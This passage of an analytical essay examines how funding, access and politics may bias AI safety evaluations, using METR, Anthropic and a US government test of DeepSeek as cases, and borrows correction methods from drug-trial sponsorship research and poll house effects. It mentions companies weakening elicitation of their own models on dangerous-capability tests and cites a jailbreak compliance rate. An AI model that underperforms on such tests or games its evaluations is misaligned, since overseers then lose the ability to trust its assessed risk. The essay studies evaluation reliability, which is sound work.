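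The tokens and the personal ties belong in the record because both give METR a reason to be lenient. SE Gyges also complains about METR's size. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, which limits how much METR can check. This is a reason to doubt how thorough METR's work is, but it doesn't belong in the record of incentives, because a small team may miss good news as well as bad.

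The opposite charge is that evaluators exaggerate the danger. In a post on X, Bass (2026) argued that METR depends on Anthropic's success and also profits from public fear, which increases demand for evaluators. By his account, the Good Ventures foundation owns over $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and supports both METR's funders and groups that publicise the dangers of AI. Bass goes too far in saying that METR is on Anthropic's payroll, since METR accepts no payment from the company.

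Any one report probably has only a small effect on its evaluator's funding through AI share prices. Suppose a harsh evaluation cut Anthropic's value by 1%. A foundation with a $7.7 billion stake would lose $77 million. If it gives away 5% of its assets each year, its annual grants would fall by about $3.9 million, and an evaluator that received 2% of them would lose about $77,000 a year. That is a small sum for an organisation that raised $71 million in six months. Losing a $10 million grant by annoying a donor would cost far more, so a donor's opinions are a more plausible source of pressure than its investments.

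Share prices matter more to the field as a whole. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Up to $40 billion a year in future funding depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. If the listings failed, many evaluators would have to shrink, regardless of their findings.

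Political critics make a cruder version of the same charge. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, compares evaluators to the experts who advised social media companies on disinformation, whom the group regards as partisans posing as neutral. It objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the US government. Neither fact helps much in deciding whether one of METR's measurements is too high.

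Some people who fear extinction from AI have the opposite worry. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations have ended up helping the AI companies. A commenter on the post calls it overstated but adds that friendly, cooperative evaluation may leave powerful people too complacent about AI.

METR might overestimate how fast AI is improving, which would suit its mission, and also go too easy on how companies manage the risk, which would protect its access. Its reviews of Anthropic's February and August reports don't fit either bias neatly. METR criticised the company in ways a purely deferential evaluator would not have, but both times it accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, which an alarmist would be unlikely to have accepted. A captured evaluator might still make some criticisms to look independent, so these reviews are only moderate evidence in METR's favour.

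METR has answered its critics mainly by disclosing its possible sources of bias, including the job talks and the social ties. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its judgement calls. This bias probably favours the companies, so where METR had to make a close call about their conduct, the truth may be somewhat worse than it reported.

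### Governments as evaluators

Government evaluators have an incentive to please their governments, even if they may not need to please customers or donors. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation that found three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek worse than four American models on performance, cost and security. When tested with a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI.

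The Commerce Department promotes American business, so the record should list it as gaining when Chinese models look weak and unsafe. Another part of the same government might want tighter controls on chip exports and could gain from a finding that Chinese models are catching up. National rivalry therefore gives agencies a clear incentive to find foreign models unsafe, but whether an agency gains from finding them weak or capable depends on its goals.

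The software developer Eric Hartford replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the evaluation was a political hit piece and contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. Hartford also has a stake, because he publishes openly downloadable models that he has trained to refuse fewer requests. His point about spyware is a fair reply to Lutnick's rhetoric, but it doesn't address the 94% figure, which concerns how easily someone can misuse the model.

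A laboratory in a third country can check that figure without trusting either side, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The laboratory can download them and repeat the test. It could also check whether the comparison was fair, since companies that run their models on their own servers can add filters that a downloaded model lacks. Lutnick's broader claim that foreign AI is dangerous to rely on is much harder to test, so the American government's stake should count for more in judging it.

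International bodies may not be neutral either. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the United Nations' AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies the panel was assessing. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the report.

### Why a claim against interest keeps its force

A claim against interest is a statement that harms the party making it. People tend to trust such claims more, and a simple model shows when that trust is justified.

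Suppose an honest evaluator rates 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones "safe". The strength of a verdict is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evaluator is to give it when it is true than when it is false. For "safe", the ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The evaluator rates 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones "unsafe", so the ratio for that verdict is 0.8/0.1, or 8.

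Suppose the source may be captured, meaning it says "safe" whatever the test shows. Let *h* be the probability that it is honest. It then says "safe" about a safe model with probability 0.9*h* + (1 − *h*), and about an unsafe model with probability 0.2*h* + (1 − *h*). If *h* is 0.5, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.60, and their ratio falls to about 1.6. A reader who started at even odds would end up 61% confident that the model is safe, instead of 82%.

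Under these assumptions, only an honest source says "unsafe". If *h* is the probability that the source is honest, the probability of an "unsafe" report is 0.8*h* when the AI model is unsafe and 0.1*h* when it is safe. The *h* cancels, so the likelihood ratio is still 8.

| Probability that the source is honest | Ratio for "safe" | Ratio for "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 8 |
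| 0.5 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 8 |

Even a 10% chance that a source is captured cuts the likelihood ratio of its "safe" verdict by more than a quarter, because a captured source approves every unsafe model, while an honest test approves only a fifth of them.

The verdict is also evidence about whether the source is honest. If half of all models are safe, an honest source says "safe" 55% of the time and a captured one says it every time. A reader who was 50% confident that the source is honest should therefore be only about 35% confident after hearing "safe", even before anyone knows whether the model is safe.

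The same reasoning applies in reverse to a source that benefits from alarm. If there is a 50% chance that an advocacy group would say "unsafe" about anything, the ratio for its "unsafe" falls from 8 to about 1.6, while the ratio for its "safe" stays at 4.5. A "safe" verdict from a group that campaigns against AI companies is therefore stronger evidence than the same verdict from the company itself. The record has to show whether each claim serves or goes against the source's interest, because a reader who discounts every claim from a source with a stake equally will underrate the most informative ones.

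### When an admission is really marketing

The ratio of 8 holds only if a captured source never says "unsafe". AI companies sometimes have a reason to say it, because warning that a model is powerful can also advertise it. If a captured source says "unsafe" 10% of the time, whatever the truth, and the chance of honesty is still 50%, the ratio for "unsafe" becomes (0.40 + 0.05)/(0.05 + 0.05), or 4.5. At 30%, the ratio is 2.75, so a fairly small tendency to give dramatic warnings is enough to remove most of the extra weight of an "unsafe" verdict.

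An admission is more credible when the company would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Saying "Our model is so powerful that it worries us" at a product launch risks little and may attract customers. A company that says "Our safeguards failed on these requests, so we are delaying the launch" loses money and gives outsiders something to check. Admissions of poor safeguards are generally more convincing than admissions of great capability, because few customers want a product with poor safeguards.

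An evaluator's incentives also depend on its audience. Anthropic's warning about its research threshold in its stock-market filing protected it from investors who might later sue over an undisclosed risk. Some of those investors may also have liked the idea that its research was speeding up. Anthropic had less to gain from the franker wording in the private version of its August report. That wording deserves more weight than the filing because it weakened Anthropic's public position and reached people who were about to write a review of it.

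Some admissions are sincere but require the company to give up little. Anthropic was probably right that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture itself, and it had no obvious reason to say so if it believed otherwise. But the remark committed Anthropic to nothing, and the company kept paying Accenture. The remark is good evidence about how to fund evaluators, but it does little to show that Anthropic would be as frank about a finding that forced it to cancel a product launch.

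## How much funding changes results: evidence from medicine and other fields

A reader who knows which way an evaluator might lean still has to decide how far to correct its results. Medicine has the best evidence on this, because companies and public bodies have run many trials of similar products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with those with other funders. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

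If half of independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of company-funded studies would, which is a moderate difference. On those numbers, roughly four in five of the favourable company-funded results would have been favourable under another funder.

The review's evidence is weakest on harms, which are the main subject of AI safety evaluations. Company-funded studies were 1.37 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on harms, but that figure comes from only four papers and has a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93. Lundh and colleagues describe the harms results of the two groups as similar, but the data are also compatible with a large bias in either direction.

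Other summaries look more alarming, partly because they use odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* cites an earlier estimate that company sponsorship multiplied the odds of a pro-industry conclusion by 3.6. If two-thirds of independent studies reach such a conclusion, the odds are 2 to 1. Multiplying by 3.6 gives 7.2 to 1, or 88% of sponsored studies. That is about 1.3 times two-thirds, so the 3.6 and Cochrane's 1.34 could describe much the same bias.

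### Separating the funder from the product

Companies might get better results simply because they pay for trials of better drugs. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) examined trials in which a company had compared its own antipsychotic drug with a rival's. Two physicians read 30 abstracts with the drugs' names and doses masked and judged which drug each one favoured. In 27 of them, it was the sponsor's. When different companies had tested the same pair of drugs, their conclusions tended to contradict each other, which a difference in quality between the drugs can't explain.

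Trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, show a similar pattern. UCSF's *Drug company funding of drug trials greatly influences outcome* (2007) describes an analysis of 192 comparisons, in which trials whose results favoured the drug under test were about 20 times more likely to have been funded by its maker.

The most careful estimate comes from *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), which compared trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. One pair was Effexor, made by Wyeth, and Prozac, made by Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

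In trials sponsored by the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this comparison is the difference between the two advantages, 14 points. Subtracting the placebo result first matters because patients in the sponsored trials were evidently more likely to improve whatever they took.

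Oostrom found that, across 509 published trials, sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's advantage, about half of the average advantage of 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 10 percentage points more likely, on a base of 24%, to beat the others in the trial by a statistically significant margin. The 0.17 effect fell to 0.14 after adjusting for how long the drug had been on the market, since early trials can overstate a drug's benefit by chance.

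Oostrom also found that companies fund more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors to test them against. Simple comparisons of company-funded and independent studies, including most of those behind Cochrane's figures, therefore mix the funder's influence with real differences between products.

### Where the effect is larger, absent or reversed

*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a study by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the work. Among the 35 studies that tested an intervention, none of the 16 with only industry money reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19. If funding made no difference, the chance that all seven unfavourable results would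 come from those 19 studies would be less than 1%.

That result may not be typical of food research. *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions*, a position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences, says that studies sponsored by food companies are not necessarily more biased, but accepts that there is evidence of bias in research on artificially sweetened drinks and weight.

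Funding seems to affect results more when the right answer is open to argument. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* compares 89 economic studies of whether statins are worth their price. Nearly all the studies of people who already had heart disease favoured statins, with unfavourable or neutral conclusions in none of the 30 industry-sponsored studies and only two of the 16 others. For people who did not yet have heart disease, none of the 24 industry-sponsored studies reached such a conclusion, but 11 of the 19 others did. These studies depend on assumptions about future prices, risks and benefits, as many AI risk assessments do. A company's estimate of catastrophic risk therefore probably leaves more room for bias than its score on a fixed set of mathematics questions.

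Some fields show no funding effect. *Industry-funded versus non-profit-funded critical care research* (Cristea, 2018) examined 568 randomised trials in intensive care and found no evidence that industry money led to better results. The main measure was 1.10 (interval 0.96 to 1.26), where 1 means no difference. Conclusions unfavourable to the new treatment were about as common with industry funding (21.3%) as without it (18.2%).

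The size of the gap varies even within one set of trials. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* covers trials from 2013 to 2015. In cancer trials, a new treatment multiplied the odds of a good outcome by 1.89 with for-profit funding, 1.55 with mixed funding and 1.13 with nonprofit funding. Trials of devices and procedures showed no difference by funding source. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and about 80% of those with mixed funding, which suggests that sharing control reduces bias a little. But companies may choose to fund trials of their most promising products alone, which would produce the same pattern.

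Industry-funded studies sometimes report smaller benefits than other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found this in animal experiments on statins. A plausible reason is that academics need striking results to build a career, while a company needs to know whether a drug works before spending heavily on human trials. Yet the industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of the 28 others). An AI company may likewise want accurate internal tests but a flattering public summary of them.

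### How a funder gets a better result

A company rarely needs to falsify anything. It can influence a study at several points, and each has a close counterpart in AI.

The easiest way to influence a result is through the choice of comparison. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* found that, in trials of biologics (drugs made from living cells), 85% of industry-funded studies reported success, compared with 67% of other studies. The figures were 85% and 71% among trials that compared the drug with another active treatment, and 89% and 80% among those with a placebo or no comparison. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, so the choice of comparison may account for part of the overall gap, though splitting the trials also left fewer in each group. In AI, an evaluator who wants a model to look harmless can compare its users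 with people using a good search engine, while one who wants it to look dangerous can compare them with people who have no help. A company that reports whether its research has sped up is also choosing a baseline.

The choice of dose can also favor a sponsor's drug. Heres and colleagues found that rival manufacturers sometimes tested risperidone at up to 12 mg a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had put the best range at 4 to 8 mg and linked higher doses to more side effects without more benefit. Risperidone's own maker used 2 to 6 mg. Other trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. In AI evaluations, the equivalent of dose is elicitation. A company knows how to get the best out of its own model and may run a competitor's on default settings. When the test is for a dangerous capability, the company instead gains from weak elicitation of its own model.

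The choice of outcome and statistical standard can also favour a company's product. In some of the antipsychotic trials, a company could declare its drug as good as the rival if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers, when looking for benefits to users' well-being, accepted any result with less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. Work with Meta on the 2020 American election used a stricter method that corrects for running many tests. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump, but the correction raised the probability of a chance result from 1.5% to 7.6%. That was too high to count as an effect, though it would have counted under the standard used for benefits. The stricter method is good practice, but applying it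 mainly to possible harms makes a product look better than it is.

AI companies have many outcomes to choose from and can publicize just one in a press release. If two models are equally good and a company compares them on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 64% chance that at least one benchmark shows a significant difference at the usual 5% level.

A company can also leave a study unpublished, and in Oostrom's data this mattered most. Adding the unpublished trials that Oostrom could find reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more trials were missing altogether. Only 23% of the 163 suitable trials registered between 2006 and 2010 had results in the data. Oostrom estimated that with a full set of trials, the sponsorship effect would fall by about 50% or 90%, depending on the assumptions about the missing ones. These figures have large margins of error. AI companies run many tests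 that nobody outside sees, so the same problem probably arises in AI. A later section deals with how to allow for it.

Funding can also influence how results are interpreted. Conclusions were less likely to agree with the results in company-funded studies than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). A second Cochrane review looked at systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. Reviews whose authors had financial conflicts of interest were about twice as likely to reach conclusions that favoured the treatment, although the two studies that compared the reviews' results found no evidence of a difference. In AI, this bias can enter when a company summarises a table of scores with a phrase such as "very low risk". A reader can avoid much of it by using the numbers in the company's report and ignoring the summary.

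Finally, a funder can choose researchers who already share its views. Suppose ten laboratories study whether a product is harmful. Five use short experiments that find no harm, and five use long ones that do. If a company's grants allow the first five to double their output, the share of published studies that find harm falls from a half to a third, even though every researcher is honest and none has changed methods. Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team call this industrial selection. An AI company that gives access to evaluators whose methods it finds reasonable may unintentionally have the same effect. The effect is hard to detect from any one evaluation, because nothing in that evaluation is wrong.

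### Why judging the methods is not enough

Many scientists would say that none of this justifies considering who funded a study, because a careful reader can check its methods. They would add that discounting a sound trial because of who paid for it is unfair to the researchers and throws away good evidence.

Checking a study's methods is sometimes enough to identify weak work. Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues (2008), in *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, scored the quality of 39 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, on a scale from 0 to 7. The median was 2.5 for those with industry support and 6 for those with nonprofit support or none. A reader using this scale could have marked down the weak ones without knowing who funded them.

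For individual trials, however, the funding effect remains after the usual quality checks. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-funded and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Company-funded studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader relying only on these checks would have trusted the company-funded studies slightly more than the others, even though the company-funded studies had more favourable results.

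Oostrom's results support the same conclusion. Controlling for the size and length of the trial, the dose, and the patients' age, sex, dropout rate and severity of illness reduced the sponsorship effect only from 0.17 to 0.16. Oostrom estimates that the features she could observe account for 4% of the effect, but the interval runs from −38% to 45%, so trial design could still matter a good deal. The results also don't refute Heres and colleagues' complaints about doses, because most of Oostrom's trials were of antidepressants, and the antipsychotic trials alone were too few to show a clear effect of any kind. Heres and colleagues themselves called their list of biases speculative and mostly subtle.

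Standard quality checks miss so much because they assess how well a trial answered its question, but not whether the question was fair or how many other trials the company ran. A specialist might notice that a rival drug's dose was too high, but can't detect unpublished trials by reading a published one. The funder's identity is useful as a rough proxy for what the reader can't see. A reader who knew every choice the evaluator had made, including which tests it ran and dropped, would learn nothing more from knowing the funder.

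In 2005, medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and the sponsorship effect in Oostrom's data then shrank significantly. Other rules on openness changed at about the same time, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Still, readers should discount an AI evaluation only a little for its funding if the evaluators announced the tests and scoring beforehand, published every result and let outsiders repeat the work. They should discount it much more if it has a short methods section and a redacted appendix.

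### Do readers discount too much?

In 2012 Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors use information about funding by giving 269 physicians summaries of trials of three invented drugs. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) describes 27 versions of the summaries, one for each combination of drug, rigour (low, medium or high) and funding (industry, government or not mentioned). The physicians recognised rigour, but they were also less willing to believe and act on industry-funded trials. They marked down good and bad industry-funded trials by similar amounts, as Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012).

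Kesselheim and colleagues found this worrying because they thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its rigour. But the physicians' response may have been reasonable, because a large company-funded trial can have the same bias as a small one. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* adds that readers can't see withheld data, unpublished trials or ghostwriting, and that it is rational to mark down industry-funded work if these problems are more common in it. It is unclear how much to mark it down.

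The experiment may also exaggerate how sceptical doctors are. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the participants knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the role of funding disclosures. Knowing this probably made them pay more attention to the funding line.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, hid their purpose from participants and got a different result. In their survey, 395 Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of an invented antipsychotic trial, with or without a disclosure of industry funding. On a ten-point scale, they rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet their average agreement that a drug company can influence a study's results was 8 out of 10. *Reporting funding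 source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial among general practitioners, also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on readers' confidence.

Readers of AI evaluations probably make both mistakes. Someone looking for a conflict of interest will find one and may dismiss the whole evaluation, while someone skimming a model's launch announcement may forget that the company tested its own model. Deciding how much to discount for funding before reading the result guards against both. It also helps to discount only once. If a reader has already corrected a comparison because the rival's model had poor prompts, also applying the full discount for funding would partly count the same fault twice.

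### What studies of AI and technology research have measured

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that industry ties are common in research on AI and social media. They measure ties, attention and choice of topic, which are much easier to count than bias in results.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Almost 28% had at least one author from a company, and in 2024 the share was more than a third. Bosten and Kleinberg left it to future work to examine whether papers with company authors present their findings differently.

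Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted papers as industry-funded only if they acknowledged direct funding from industry. At ten leading AI conferences, the industry-funded share rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. Anyone who weighs evidence by how often it comes up will therefore give industry-funded work more weight than its share of papers justifies. The higher citation rates may reflect better computers and researchers as well as influence, and they don't show whether the findings are biased.

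Undisclosed ties are a larger problem in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals and found that 49% had an author who had recently worked with, worked for or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the articles revealed such a tie. Papers with ties got about twice as much attention as those without. They were also unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern could shift blame from the platforms to their users, although the data don't establish that funding caused it.

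None of these studies compares the safety results of industry-funded and independent evaluations. The closest AI equivalent of Oostrom's study would compare the scores that evaluators with different funders reported for the same version of a model on the same test. Such pairs of scores exist, but they are scattered, and the evaluators seldom describe their elicitation well enough to show whether they ran the same test.

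### What size of correction to borrow

Until someone does that study, any figure for AI has to come from other fields. Cochrane's ratio can be applied to the earlier model, in which captured evaluators call every model safe, while honest ones call 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe models safe, or 55% of an even mix. If companies call models safe 1.27 times as often as honest evaluators do, they call about 70% of that mix safe. In the model, this means that about a third of companies are captured and the rest are honest. The likelihood ratio for a company's "safe" verdict is then (0.9 × 0.67 + 0.33)/(0.2 × 0.67 + 0.33), or about 2.0, compared with 4.5 for an honest evaluator's.

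| Funding effect borrowed | How often companies say "safe" | Likelihood ratio for "safe" | Confidence after "safe", starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in intensive care | 55% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Cochrane, low end (1.17) | 64% | 2.5 | 72% |
| Cochrane, central (1.27) | 70% | 2.0 | 67% |
| Cochrane, high end (1.37) | 75% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Drink studies (odds four times higher) | 83% | 1.4 | 58% |

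A company's good news about its own model is therefore evidence, but much weaker evidence than the same news from a disinterested source. The central row is a reasonable default, though it may be too harsh because it treats the whole gap in medicine as bias when companies also fund better products. It may also be too lenient, because AI companies have no equivalent of medicine's registered trials and their risk assessments involve more judgement than counting how many patients recovered.

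For numerical comparisons, Oostrom's estimate is more useful. Sponsorship added 0.17 to an average advantage of 0.35. Removing that bias would cut a sponsored drug's advantage by a third if 0.35 were typical of unsponsored drugs (0.17 out of 0.52), and by about half if it were typical of sponsored ones (0.17 out of 0.35). The average mixes both kinds, so the right cut is somewhere between the two. If a company reports that its safeguards block 30 percentage points more attacks than a rival's, a reader with no other information might expect an advantage of 15 to 20 points.

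Readers may need to discount a company's reported advantage more when comparing it with a rival's report than with an independent one. When Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials with one another, the sponsorship effect was 83% of the average advantage, compared with 39% when the alternative was an unsponsored trial. Each rival biases the result in its own favor, so the gap between their reports contains both biases. Averaging the two results makes sense if the biases are equally strong, but a reader rarely knows whether they are.

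These findings don't provide a percentage by which to adjust a 1% estimate of catastrophic risk or a claim that research has sped up by a factor of 1.9. Drug trials measure how much better one treatment is than another, and a bias in that difference can't be converted in any fixed way into a bias in a probability or a growth rate. For such claims, the medical evidence supports a guess about the direction of the bias and a wider margin of error, which the section on combining estimates quantifies. The studies also provide little evidence about how the need for access affects evaluators like METR, because they looked mainly at money and employment.

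The size of the funding effect is so uncertain that a modest amount of direct evidence should outweigh a figure borrowed from other fields. Intensive care trials would have needed no discount, while a cut of a third would have been far too small for some of the drink studies. Cochrane's interval of 1.17 to 1.37 describes the uncertainty about medicine's average, and an individual AI company could easily fall outside it. A reader can start to measure that company's bias directly by comparing several of its results with other evaluators' results for the same models.

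## Measuring how far each evaluator consistently runs high or low

Poll analysts routinely make this kind of comparison, then use the election result to see which firms were right. AI evaluations can rarely be checked against a comparable outcome, which limits how much of the method carries over.

### How poll averages correct for house effects

Jackman's *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005) studied the 2004 Australian federal election. Between June and October, five organisations published 66 polls. Their estimates of the governing Coalition's share of the vote against Labor ran from 42% to 54%, a wider range than the results of the 22 elections from 1949 to 2001. Differences between the organisations accounted for 41% of the variation.

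Jackman treated each poll as the sum of three parts:

poll result = true support on that day + house effect of the firm + random error

True support can drift, but only in small random steps, so polls taken just before and after a given day help to estimate it. The house effect stays the same throughout the campaign. On the final day, true support must equal the election result, 52.74%. Without that constraint, Jackman writes, "the model unravels", because a series of low polls could mean either low support or firms that all run low.

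The middle column below gives Jackman's estimates. The last column gives the estimates someone would have reached without knowing the result, by assuming that the five firms were right on average.

| Firm | House effect against the election result (points) | House effect against the five firms' average |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| ACNielsen | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| Newspoll | −2.9 | −0.1 |
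| Roy Morgan | −4.9 | −2.1 |
| ANU/ninemsn (online) | −5.7 | −2.9 |

Galaxy was almost exactly right, but measured against the average it looks as biased as the online poll, which was the worst of the five. Newspoll was nearly 3 points off but looks perfect by the same measure. Jackman made this assumption in a pre-election version of the paper, and the election result contradicted it.

Anyone who publishes a poll average during a campaign still has to make a similar assumption. Silver Bulletin, the statistician Nate Silver's site, first averages the uncorrected polls, then measures how far each firm runs from that average. It corrects the polls, averages them again, and repeats the process until the answer stops improving. Firms with better records have more influence on the average. Another polling site, FiftyPlusOne, measures each firm's lean across all the races it polls, and finds that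 some firms consistently favour one party by 1 to 4 points. Some analysts, such as Decision Desk HQ, make no adjustment for house effects (Rakich, 2026, *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts*).

FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin both adjust polls paid for by a campaign or a partisan group. FiftyPlusOne found that such polls of House and Senate races since 1998 overstated support for the sponsor's side by about 2 points. It corrects them by that amount and gives them about half the usual weight. For national polls on control of Congress, Silver Bulletin starts by assuming that a partisan poll overstates support for its sponsor's side by about 1.7 points, and drops that assumption as evidence about the firm accumulates. It also leaves partisan polls out of the reference average it uses to judge other polls, so even a large number of them can't shift that average.

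For polls of individual races, Silver Bulletin puts the historical bias at about 4 points, while FiftyPlusOne's figure is 2. The two may agree if FiftyPlusOne's figure refers to one candidate's share of the vote. A 2-point change in that share changes the gap between two candidates by about 4 points, because most of what one gains, the other loses.

### The error that all the firms share

Correcting for house effects makes the firms agree, but it can't remove a mistake they all make. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared the results of 608 American state elections between 1998 and 2014 with 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of the campaigns. The typical error was 3.5 points on a candidate's share of the vote, about twice what most published margins implied. A 95% margin should include the result 95 times in 100, but margins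 from the usual formula included it 73 times in 100 for Senate polls, 74 for governors and 88 for presidential races.

Polls of the same election shared much of this error. The shared part averaged 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in races for governor and 1.2 in presidential races. If the shared errors follow a bell curve, they make up roughly half of the total squared error in Senate polls. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that polls share errors because firms miss the same hard-to-reach people and make similar guesses about who will vote. Across all years combined, the errors favoured neither party, so adding a fixed number of points could not have removed them.

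The elections of November 2026 showed the same thing. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) found that polls got the direction right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) found that Democrats beat their final polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of about 2.8 points since 1998. (This 3.5 refers to the lead in an average of polls, while the 3.5 above refers to one candidate's share in a single poll.) Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. Morris mainly blames the firms' models of who would turn out, and thinks those that relied most on people's past voting did worst.

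Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, compared five firms' final polls in six close Senate races, though only two of the firms polled all six. The average error ranged from 2.1 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every poll that missed by more than 5 points understated the Democrats.

Correcting towards the average could have made a good poll worse. AtlasIntel's final poll of the national House vote had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, while Silver Bulletin's average was 8.9. An analyst who took the 5-point gap for a house effect would have moved AtlasIntel's figure down towards 9, but Morris projects a final lead of about 14. The journalist Neal Rothschild (2026) reports in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* that AtlasIntel put itself first in its own ranking of pollsters, using its own projection of the result.

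### The same model for AI evaluators

For AI, the model becomes:

score = true level of the AI system + house effect of the evaluator + random error

The true level is what a sound test with full elicitation would find. Suppose four evaluators each tested the same three past models on the same dangerous tasks and reported the percentage of tasks each model completed. The numbers are invented.

| Evaluator | Model A | Model B | Model C | House effect around the average |
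|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 12 | 32 | 52 | −8 |
| Contractor | 16 | 36 | 56 | −4 |
| University | 22 | 42 | 62 | +2 |
| Advocacy group | 30 | 50 | 70 | +10 |
| Average | 20 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

The last column is each score minus the average score for that model. The company reported 12% for model A, 8 points below the average of 20%, and was also 8 points low on models B and C. With real scores, the three differences would vary, and the house effect would be their average.

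Three AI models are enough to separate house effects from chance here because four evaluators produced twelve scores. Once an anchor is fixed, the statistical model has six unknowns: the three AI models' levels and three house effects, which determine the fourth. That leaves six degrees of freedom for checking how well the statistical model fits. No such check is possible when two evaluators have tested only one AI model between them. If one reports 32% and the other 42%, the 10-point gap could come from a house effect, chance or both.

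In this example, the company runs lowest and the advocacy group highest, which fits their incentives. But the calculation did not use their incentives, and weak elicitation could produce the same pattern.

### Choosing the anchor

The table determines only the differences between evaluators and between models. The company's scores run 18 points below the advocacy group's, and model B completes 20 percentage points more of the tasks than model A. The table can't determine any model's true level or any evaluator's house effect, because adding 2 points to every true level and subtracting 2 from every house effect would leave their sums, the published scores, unchanged.

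| Anchor | Company | Contractor | University | Advocacy group | Levels of models A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
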